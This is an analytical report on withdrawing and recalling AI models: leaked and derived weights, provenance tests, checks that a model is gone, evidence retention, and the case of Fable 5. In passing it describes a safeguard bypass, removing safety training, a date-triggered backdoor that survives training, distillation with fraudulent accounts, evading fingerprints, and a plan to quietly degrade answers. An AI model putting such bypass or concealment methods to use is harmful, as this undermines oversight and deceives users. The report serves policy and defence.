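US trade-secret law offers the fastest of these remedies. In extraordinary circumstances, a federal judge can order the seizure of stolen files without warning the person who has them, and must then hold a hearing within seven days. This could work if an employee has taken the weights home on a drive. If the employee has already posted them online, the owner can still sue the employee but will struggle to stop strangers who found the files there.

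Leaks can also come from trusted partners. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a version of a model that the French company had not published. The file had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify the source of a leak. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that the model was genuine, and it continued to circulate.

A leak may also come just before a planned release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions that the largest Llama 3.1 model reportedly leaked before Meta published it. The report advises developers of closed models to plan for leaks too, because safeguards that help with open models would probably also help with leaked ones.

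### Proposals to keep control after release

The simplest proposal is to delay publication. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, monitors how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing serious goes wrong. Until then, it can still withdraw the model. Meta's attempt to limit LLaMA to approved researchers failed because they received the weights themselves.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed stronger safeguards. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its announced date and published the weights on August 28. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic tested a copy with the safety restrictions removed in September, and the copy complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the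 result is consistent with what researchers have found in other open models. Two weeks of work on safeguards can't protect a model from people who can change its weights, so a short delay is useful mainly if the developer is willing to cancel the release.

Casper and colleagues review several technical ways to let people run a model on their own machines without giving them full control of it.

In split deployment, users run most of the model themselves, but the developer keeps some of its layers (the successive stages of calculation) on its own server. Switching off the server disables every copy. Researchers have built such systems, mostly to run large models on small devices or keep users' data private. An attacker can get around the shutdown by reconstructing the missing layers or training substitutes. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and nobody knows how much harder it gets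 with large models. Split deployment is also slow, because the two parts must communicate for every token. A 50-millisecond delay each time would add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer.

Hardware locking ties the weights to approved chips, which won't run them without the right credentials. Casper and colleagues think it could help only in niche uses, because it requires specialised hardware that many developers and users don't have. A determined owner may also be able to break it. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which anyone running a model at home has. Once someone extracts the unprotected weights, the lock no longer restricts copies made from them.

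Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to prepare questions for it. The developer could then disable the model by refusing to prepare any more. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, at least 7,000 times as many.

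A developer can release weights under a licence that expires, but the model will still run after the expiry date. To enforce the date, the developer could encrypt the weights and issue keys that expire, as it could for a private installation. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and its owner can save the decrypted files and run the model without a key. Training the model to stop answering after a certain date would be even weaker, because the current date has to come from the text the model receives, and the user can leave it out or give a false one. No leading developer is known to have published a large model with a working expiry date.

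### Does this count against open release?

If a hosted model causes $1 million of harm a day and the developer withdraws it after 30 days, the harm totals $30 million. An open model with the same fault could stay in use for two years and cause up to $730 million. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every check before release matters more because copied weights can't be withdrawn. The most relevant check is to deliberately train the model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become, but few developers seem to do this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so before release.

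Developers can argue that one more release adds little risk when similar models are already public. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical biological work, but other open models did about as well. This argument is a good defence of that release, but it becomes less convincing when every developer uses it, because each release adds a little to what is permanently available.

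The permanence of copied weights also protects users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate" as one benefit of open models. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, companies running open models on their own servers kept access to them. Users can also turn to an open model when another model refuses a task. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, its security team first tried a leading American model, which could not help because of its guardrails. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the team then used GLM-5.2, an open model, to detect the attack and work out its extent.

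People draw different lessons from that case. *When guardrails go wrong* presents it as evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI replies that this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

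Both sides are describing the same property, which is that nobody can withdraw the model, whether the reason is good or bad. But users can be protected from a sudden withdrawal without the most dangerous model being open. If a hospital's main supplier disappeared, for example, the hospital could keep writing summaries with an open model from a year ago. The case for making models permanently available is therefore strong for those whose abilities are already widespread, and much weaker for the first model that can do something catastrophic.

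### How long withdrawing a closed model can help

Withdrawing a closed model makes an ability unavailable only until another model offers it. Even if every developer of closed models cooperated, an open model would eventually catch up, and nobody could withdraw it. Epoch AI estimates that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and late May 2026.

Epoch AI calculated the gap by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It counted an open model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each using a different random sample of the test results. If catching up instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grows to six months.

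Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's testing body, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models, as AISI did for cyberattacks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a published index of general ability.

| Estimate | Open model | Closed models at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | The best on each day | The best at an earlier date | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
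| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best at an earlier date | 6–7 months |

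The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, by using outside hosting companies that run the open models badly. Developers of closed models also don't release some of their best models.

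Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release. If it had never returned, a lag of four to eight months for open models suggests that one would have matched it between October 2026 and February 2027. Withdrawing it four months after release would have gained at most another four months, and possibly nothing, because more of the harm would have moved to other models as they caught up.

Open-weight models can catch up on a single ability faster than they do on average. According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8% for Fable 5. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 80 days after Fable 5's release. GLM-5.3 was behind Fable 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on one test of that skill it came close to Mythos Preview, an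 older model released in April, less than five months earlier. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 successes for Mythos Preview. Officials who want to hold back a particular ability should measure the gap for that ability, because the average gap could be off by months in either direction.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers can use similar models without safeguards. A withdrawal that also cuts off defenders wastes much of that time. The US government therefore used the time better with its letter of June 26, which restored trusted organisations' access to Mythos 5, than with its original order.

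## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions

Many people who download a model modify it, and some developers adapt hosted models for paying customers. When a developer withdraws the original, these derivative models may keep running and may still have the fault that led to the withdrawal. The table begins with the versions the original developer can reach most easily.

| Version | What it consists of | Does withdrawing the base model disable it? | Does a fault in the base carry over? |
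|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the developer's service | Changed weights that the developer keeps | Yes, if the developer includes it in the withdrawal | Usually |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | Only for people without a copy of the base | Usually, because the base's own weights stay the same |
| Full fine-tune of open weights | A complete new set of weights | No | Often, though further training can weaken it |
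| Merge | The combined weights of several models | No | It depends on the mix |
| Distilled model | Its own weights, trained on the original's answers | No, but the supply of new answers ends | Mainly if the fault appears in those answers |

### How faults carry over

The bypass Amazon found in Fable 5 exploited a gap in the safeguards around the model, so a hosted fine-tune behind the same classifiers would have the same gap.

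A fault in the weights can survive further training. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a faulty base model to write insurance letters therefore can't assume that fine-tuning has removed the fault.

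An adapter is a file of adjustments to a base model's weights, often less than 1% of the base's size. It works only with the base it was made for. Anyone with a copy of the base can keep using the adapter even if the developer deletes the base's download page. The adapter's maker can also merge the adjustments into the base and publish the result as a complete model.

Merges are less predictable. If a faulty model contributes 30% of a merge, the fault may disappear or remain at full strength, so someone has to test the merged model.

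A distilled model can inherit faults from two other models. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six small models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. Each small model could therefore have faults from its original Qwen or Llama weights as well as from R1's answers.

Checking the answers used to train a distilled model may not reveal every trait it inherits from the original. In a 2025 experiment, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different bases, so the risk is greatest when the original and distilled models share a base.

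### Distillation as a way around withdrawal

Anyone distilling a hosted model has to collect its answers before the provider withdraws it, but can train on them at any time afterwards. Collecting 800,000 answers in the three days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 would have required about three requests a second. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If 800,000 requests were spread over 24,000 accounts, each account would send about 33 in three days, which would look like ordinary use.

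The distilled model would still have lacked much of the ability that worried the government. Fable 5's classifiers blocked many dangerous requests, so most of the answers would have been harmless. A student model also learns best what its examples cover, and 800,000 answers about ordinary programming wouldn't give it all of Fable 5's ability to attack computer systems. Distillation is more useful to a competitor who wants a good general model than to an attacker who wants one blocked ability, unless the attacker also has a jailbreak that works thousands of times.

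### What happens to customers' hosted fine-tunes

A company that fine-tunes a hosted model normally doesn't receive the resulting weights, so it can't move the model to another supplier. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as their base model. Microsoft, which sells the same models through its own cloud, keeps the fine-tuned versions longer. The table compares OpenAI's dates for GPT-4.1 with those in Microsoft's June 2026 schedule.

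| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| The base model stops | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2026 |
| Existing customers can no longer train new versions | January 6, 2027 | April 14, 2027 at the earliest |
| Fine-tuned versions stop | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |

On Microsoft's service, fine-tuned versions can keep answering customers for a year after their base model is retired. This is helpful in a planned retirement but dangerous if the base model has a serious fault. A request to a retired base model returns the error "410 Gone", but this doesn't show whether its fine-tuned versions are still running, because they follow a separate schedule. An emergency order should expressly name the fine-tuned versions.

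When Microsoft extended support for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, it acknowledged that not every customer could retrain and test a model in the few months before the base model was retired. Its June schedule later moved the planned shutdown of these versions from March 31 to October 1, 2027. If a base model were withdrawn in an emergency, customers might have only hours to retrain and test a replacement.

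Moving a fine-tuned model to another base also takes more work than switching between ordinary models. A summary of Microsoft's guidance by news.baeke.info (2026) reports that many ordinary deployments upgrade automatically, but fine-tuned ones don't, and their owners have to retrain or distill them. An adapter or fine-tune for GPT-4.1 doesn't fit GPT-6. The customer has to find its old training examples, train the new base on them, and repeat all its tests, because the new version may make different mistakes.

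OpenAI's customers may not be able to retrain their models on its platform. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and to inactive ones on July 2. It will stop accepting new jobs from all other customers on January 6, 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the money and computing power spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted.

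Some of the fine-tuning work can be saved. A newer model with detailed instructions may do the job without fine-tuning. The training examples can also be reused, so customers should store them, along with the settings and tests, outside the supplier's platform. If the work is critical, customers can also fine-tune a second base model from another supplier in advance. They could train it on their current model's answers, but should check the contract first, since OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' answers to develop competing models.

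### Declared ancestry

A developer first has to find the derivatives that exist outside its own service. The easiest method is to read what their publishers declare. Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the site's models name no parent. Some of these are original models with no parent to name, so the share of derivatives that name no parent is probably lower.

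*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the declared links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, some of which form chains of nearly 40 generations. Warnings can get lost along such a chain. A parent's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have documentation labelled as automatically generated.

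Most people use a base model or a version close to it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models that have been modified two or more times. A developer short of time should therefore start with the most popular models made directly from the base model.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes mapping the ancestry of every model, which is still mostly unknown. Such a map would be especially useful in an emergency if it were made beforehand. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family tree of more than 500 models from their weights alone, but that is a tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face.

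### Tests of weights and behaviour

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so they stay closer to its parent's weights than to an unrelated model's. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of the weights of 15 models with those of eight possible parents. They identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and falsely matched none of the 107 unrelated pairs. But because the test included only 13 true pairs, the method could still miss up to about 20% of such pairs in wider use.

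The method can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. In one case, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. A developer could use this to estimate how much of a faulty model a merge contains, but not to tell whether the fault survived. The method requires access to the weights, so it doesn't work on a model offered only as a service. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison of weights.

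Many tests look for a single parent model, but a merged model has several, and the faulty model may be a grandparent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lists a model's likely ancestors. The list should include all the true ancestors with a chosen level of confidence. The researchers tested the method on 455 models.

Behavioural tests compare answers, so they also work on hosted models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same random prompts to a suspected derivative, its possible parents and some unrelated models, then compared the first token of each answer. Suppose the suspected derivative gives the same token as one possible parent on 45% of prompts, but matches no unrelated model on more than 30%. If chance can't explain the difference, the researchers conclude that the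 possible parent is the actual one.

When the test used 3,000 prompts on each of more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. In a withdrawal, the tester already knows which parent to look for. Almost every match was correct in that easier task, but the test still missed about the same share of derivatives. A company with 100 models derived from a faulty base might overlook 10 to 20 of them.

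When Nikolić and colleagues used more prompts, they found more derivatives but also falsely matched more models that merely behaved alike. Accuracy also depended on the choice of unrelated models. With only four, chosen at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on another. The largest models they tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced ones. Heavy retraining can also hide a model's origin, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to hide it.

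### Fingerprints

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint before release. For example, it can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later ask a suspected derivative the same question. It can also search for questions that its model already answers distinctively, which avoids changing the weights.

These questions look strange, so someone hiding a derivative can often detect them and refuse to answer. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that defeated most existing fingerprinting methods almost every time, with little loss of model quality.

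A newer fingerprinting method may be harder to defeat. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests its own fingerprint by fine-tuning two models to seem unrelated to the originals. The attacker knew exactly how the test worked but didn't have the owner's 200 private test texts. On those texts, the fine-tuned models still resembled the originals, and stronger attacks made the models much worse at ordinary tasks. But both models were small, with about 7 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and other researchers may find better attacks.

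Evasion of tests for a model's origin is a bigger problem in a copyright dispute than in a safety withdrawal. A company that hid its model's origin to avoid a licence fee will want to defeat the test. A hospital that unknowingly uses a faulty derivative has good reason to cooperate, so even a test that is easy to fool can help it.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw the model. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is using more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or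 estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

Few modifiers come close to the threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so if the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens uses one fifty-thousandth of that amount.

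Even modifiers above the threshold have to document only their own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, they also take on the extra duties for such models.

The one-third threshold is a poor measure of danger when someone removes a model's safeguards, which takes very little training but can make the model much more dangerous. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so the European Commission could argue that a small change had significantly increased the systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* treats the threshold more like a fixed rule and says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

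When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the guidelines suggest that whoever controls the weights may count as the modifier. The developer would then be responsible for a version it can switch off. If someone makes a small change to downloaded weights, the original developer may be the only provider, even though it has no access to the modified version. The authorities might then have to act against a product that contains the modified version.

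Licences can pass duties from a model to its derivatives. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models require anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the terms, and they count a model trained on Gemma's output as a derivative. But publishers often change the licence. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of models, each made up of a parent and a model derived from it, and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them. Publishers most often replaced Gemma's licence with Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't require distributors to include Gemma's terms. Some of these changes probably break the parent's terms, and people who read only the new licence won't know about duties in the old one.

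A developer could add a licence term that requires users to stop using a model after a safety notice. The EU might then no longer consider the licence open-source, because its guidelines allow few restrictions on use, although they accept proportionate safety terms. For the most advanced models, the developer would lose little, since models with systemic risk don't qualify for the open-source exemptions.

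US deletion orders define derived models much more broadly than the EU's guidelines. The FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the disputed data, without setting a minimum share. Read literally, this includes a fine-tune or merge of an affected model. A distilled model is a harder case, because its developer may have used only the affected model's answers, not the disputed data. Rite Aid also had to tell others to delete any of its images, or models made from them, that they had received. But these orders bind the company that settled, not a stranger who has downloaded its model.

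### A faulty base with three generations of derivatives

A model family can depend on a few publishers. Laufer and colleagues counted 146 declared derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, over five generations including the base. The base had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 had descendants, so the other 128 derivatives came through those two. IBM could therefore learn a lot by contacting two publishers.

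Suppose a developer discovers that its open base model inserts security holes into code. The developer deletes the download page and notifies everyone it can identify.

| Generation | Version | Does the notice arrive? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An insurer's fine-tune on the developer's service | Yes | The developer switches it off |
| 1 | An adapter on Hugging Face that names the base | Yes | People with a copy of the base can keep using it |
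| 1 | A start-up's full fine-tune that names the base | Yes | The start-up decides whether to withdraw it |
| 2 | A software company's fine-tune of the start-up's model, under a different licence | Only if the start-up or Hugging Face passes it on | The company may not know of any duty to act |
| 2 | A hobbyist's merge of the start-up's model with another, with no parent named | No | It stays online until someone tests its weights |
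| 3 | A hospital's private copy of the software company's model | Only if the company knows who its customers are | The hospital keeps using it until someone tells it |
| 3 | A chatbot distilled from the merge | No | It keeps running, perhaps with the fault |

The developer can directly contact the publishers of first-generation versions, but reaching later generations depends on other people keeping records and passing on the notice. If 80% of publishers name the parent model, a notice sent only along declared links reaches 80% of the first generation, 64% of the second and 51% of the third. If only 40% do, it reaches 40%, 16% and about 6%.

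Hugging Face could find the merge by comparing the weights of its public models with those of the faulty base. This wouldn't reveal the hospital's private copy, so the developer could also publish a test for the fault, such as a set of programming tasks that make a faulty model insert security holes. The hospital could run the test without knowing where its model came from, and keep using the model if it passed a thorough enough version. But attackers could use the same tasks to learn how to trigger the fault, so the developer should give the test privately to known users and software suppliers a few days before publishing it.

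## Checking that a model is gone, and bringing it back

Failed requests for a withdrawn model show only that one name has stopped working. The same weights may still be in use under another name, on a partner's servers or in a fine-tuned version. To confirm the withdrawal, the operator has to account for all of these copies.

### Accounting for every copy

The operator should keep an inventory of running copies from the day of release. Each entry should list the snapshot, the machines running it, every alias that leads to it, and the person who can confirm that it is off. The operator can check the inventory for its own servers by computing a checksum of the weights loaded on each one. This finds renamed copies but misses fine-tuned or compressed ones.

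Staff then send test requests from ordinary customer accounts, since their own accounts may have special access. On Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5 is available under three names, in 33 Regions and through two types of web address, so a full check would take up to 198 requests (3 × 33 × 2), which a script could send in minutes.

Sending one test request per route can still miss a partial failure. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the same share of requests still reached a withdrawn model, 100 test requests would miss the problem 45% of the time. Staff would need to send about 370 for a 95% chance of catching it. Each test should start a new conversation so that the router doesn't send every request to the same server.

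Traffic logs cover every request, so they can reveal much rarer failures. The best logs come from the machines that run the model, because a router that misdirects a request may also log it incorrectly. Once any tasks in progress have finished, the withdrawn weights should produce no tokens. Staff should keep checking for at least a month, since a monthly job or a server restored from an old backup could start the model again.

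For machines it can't reach, the developer needs written confirmation from the partner. This should identify the snapshot, the names and regions covered, and the time of the shutdown, and say what happened to fine-tuned versions and backups. It should also say whether the partner deleted the weights or only took them offline, because the developer can't tell this from test requests. For a classified installation, the customer's signed statement may be the only evidence.

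### Testing which model is answering

An old model name may keep working because the operator has redirected it to a fallback model. Asking the model what it is doesn't reliably establish which model is responding. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave only their family and developer, and that a line in the system prompt could often make them give a different identity.

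Statistical tests compare many answers instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) repeatedly sent the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counted how often two answers had the same text in the same position. If answers from different sources matched less often than answers from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the service was not behaving like the trusted copy. In trials with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median detection rate was about 77% for altered models, such as compressed or watermarked ones.

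The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them gave answers detectably different from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services all passed. The researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

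Failing the test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can change the answers too. The test can also miss a mixture of models. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a large model's answers with those of a compressed copy, the test did no better than chance. A faulty withdrawal could produce a similar mixture if most requests reached the fallback but a few still reached the old weights.

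*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that can estimate the proportions. It sends a service five simple prompts, 50 times each, such as a request to pick a number or a colour from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers can identify the model. For the four models whose costs the researchers examined, these 250 requests cost less than five cents, and the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time.

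Suppose the withdrawn model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers and the fallback picks it in 20%. If the service now picks 7 in 24% of answers, the share still coming from the withdrawn model is

(24 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 10%

With 250 answers to that question, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be zero. With 10,000 answers, it falls to about 2 points. Miao and colleagues have tested their estimates of mixtures only in simulations built from stored answers.

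Changes in settings can cause false alarms. When the researchers made large changes to GPT-6 Sol's instructions, such as adding a persona, the test wrongly reported a different model every time. The test also needs a fingerprint of the withdrawn model, which nobody can record once the model is gone, so developers and major customers should record one at release. The 5,000 answers needed cost less than a dollar for the same four models.

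Rollbacks are harder to check because the two versions are closely related. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. The company tried it on 16 combinations of models and settings in which another model supplied 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. But when the other model was an older release of the claimed one and users kept the default settings, the test detected it in 69% of trials when one company hosted the older release and in none when another did. The test requires the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model only the developer or a trusted partner could run it.

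Unofficial resellers make it harder to check from outside whether a model is gone. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 11 of them failed a fingerprint check. A reseller that still advertises a withdrawn model may therefore be serving a different one. The paper also warns that a matching fingerprint doesn't prove a model's identity, and that a service that passes once may switch models later.

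An outsider can show that a model's public name has stopped working, or that the answers returned under that name no longer match the withdrawn model's, but can't rule out that the operator is running a private copy. A dishonest operator could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the model it claims to be running.

Special hardware can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. In a trial by Cai and colleagues with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced output by less than 3%. But the certificate covers only that machine, so it can't rule out a copy elsewhere. Attacks such as TEE.fail could also make the certificate unreliable.

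### Keeping evidence of a withdrawn model

Investigators need the weights and settings to reproduce a fault, and the logs to find out whom the fault affected. But an order or a privacy law may require the operator to delete the same material.

DZone's *AI Incident Response Runbook* advises companies to spend the first hour saving the weights, system prompts, settings and logs before attempting a rollback. Following this advice literally could leave a harmful model in service for an hour. Blocking requests destroys little evidence, so staff can do that first, then copy everything before restarting servers or reassigning chips.

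Under Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about an incident before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A provider that notifies them quickly therefore has less reason to delay a repair. Standard Intelligence's *Incident Response* interprets the article more broadly than its wording, as requiring companies to save evidence before a rollback unless the system is actively causing harm.

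*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, suggests preserving evidence during the first six hours, before settling on an explanation. The developer can reach the technical evidence fastest but, as Xiyue points out, also has its business and reputation to protect. Telling an outside body early would reduce this conflict of interest. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering a national security incident.

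Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, but the company may keep what it needs for legal claims. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. It said it stored the conversations separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

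An operator could place a withdrawn model under sealed retention. It would encrypt one copy of the weights, logs and settings, store it offline, and delete all other copies. The operator, a regulator and an independent custodian could each hold part of the key, so that any two of them could open the copy together but none could open it alone. Investigators would run the model only on an isolated machine, and the custodian would delete it on a fixed date unless a court extended the retention period.

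Sealed retention has several weaknesses. A thief needs only one copy, and a government could order the key holders to open the sealed copy for another purpose. The logs may contain conversations that people wanted deleted. A checksum can show that the sealed copy is unchanged, but not that it is the only one. Like any stored model, the copy may also no longer run after a few years.

If a court or regulator orders deletion because a company built its model unlawfully, the company shouldn't hold any part of the key, because it could then keep benefiting from the model. If the model itself is dangerous, deleting it becomes the better choice once investigators have what they need.

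### Returning a model to service

Before bringing a model back, its operator should find the cause of the fault, change the model or its safeguards, and test for both the original fault and new ones. Someone independent should then repeat the most important tests. Restoring access in stages limits the harm if both rounds of testing missed a fault. Publishing what went wrong helps other developers look for the same fault. The table applies these steps to Fable 5.

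| Step | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | A review of the reported bypass | Anthropic, with the government, Amazon and others |
| Make a change | A new safety classifier | Anthropic |
| Test for the original fault | The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| Test for new faults | Anthropic found more harmless requests blocked but gave no figures | Anthropic |
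| Get an independent check | Tests of the old and new safeguards | CAISI, by Anthropic's account |
| Restore in stages | Mythos 5 for approved organisations, then Fable 5 on Anthropic's services, then partner clouds | Anthropic, after government approval |
| Publish an account | A detailed post on June 30 | Anthropic |

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says the bypass reached only requests inside this margin. The new classifier blocks the bypass, but Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* says the model underneath "hasn't fundamentally changed". Someone who finds another way past the safeguards could therefore still use its hacking abilities.

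A 99% success rate is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts did. Anthropic says the answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker, and repeated attempts could also attract attention. It didn't publish how many attempts it tested or how much they varied.

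CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the order, so it had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. Its test results would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary of them.

The staged return gave partner cloud providers time to prepare, but it didn't limit what an attacker could do with a new bypass, because all users of Anthropic's own services got Fable 5 back on the same day. Restoring access to a small share of users first would have limited that risk more.

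### What the new safeguard cost

Anthropic hasn't published how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. At launch, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions would switch to Opus 4.8, according to IlSoftware.it. That figure can't serve as a baseline for mistakes in coding, because it covered all the blocked subjects, including biology, and counted requests that the classifiers were right to block. If the share of interrupted sessions rose by even one percentage point, a service with a million coding sessions a day would have 10,000 more interruptions.

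The original filters were broad, according to early reports. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch and being switched to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards and reported that biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its own tests. It could publish a similar comparison for the June classifier by running both versions on the same harmless coding tasks.

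Outsiders can count switches because Anthropic labels them. Anthropic originally planned to weaken some answers about building advanced AI models and not tell users. After complaints, it apologised and promised to make those switches visible too, in a statement quoted by Willison. But to compare Fable 5 before and after the withdrawal, an outsider would need results from the three days when the original version was available.

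### Measuring a withdrawal

Four measures would make it easier to compare withdrawals. The table shows what is known about the two best-documented cases.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About a day from the warning to the government's order | About three days from the end of the rollout to the start of the rollback |
| Time to stop new requests | About 4 hours 40 minutes from the order, on one user's test | About a day from the start of the rollback |
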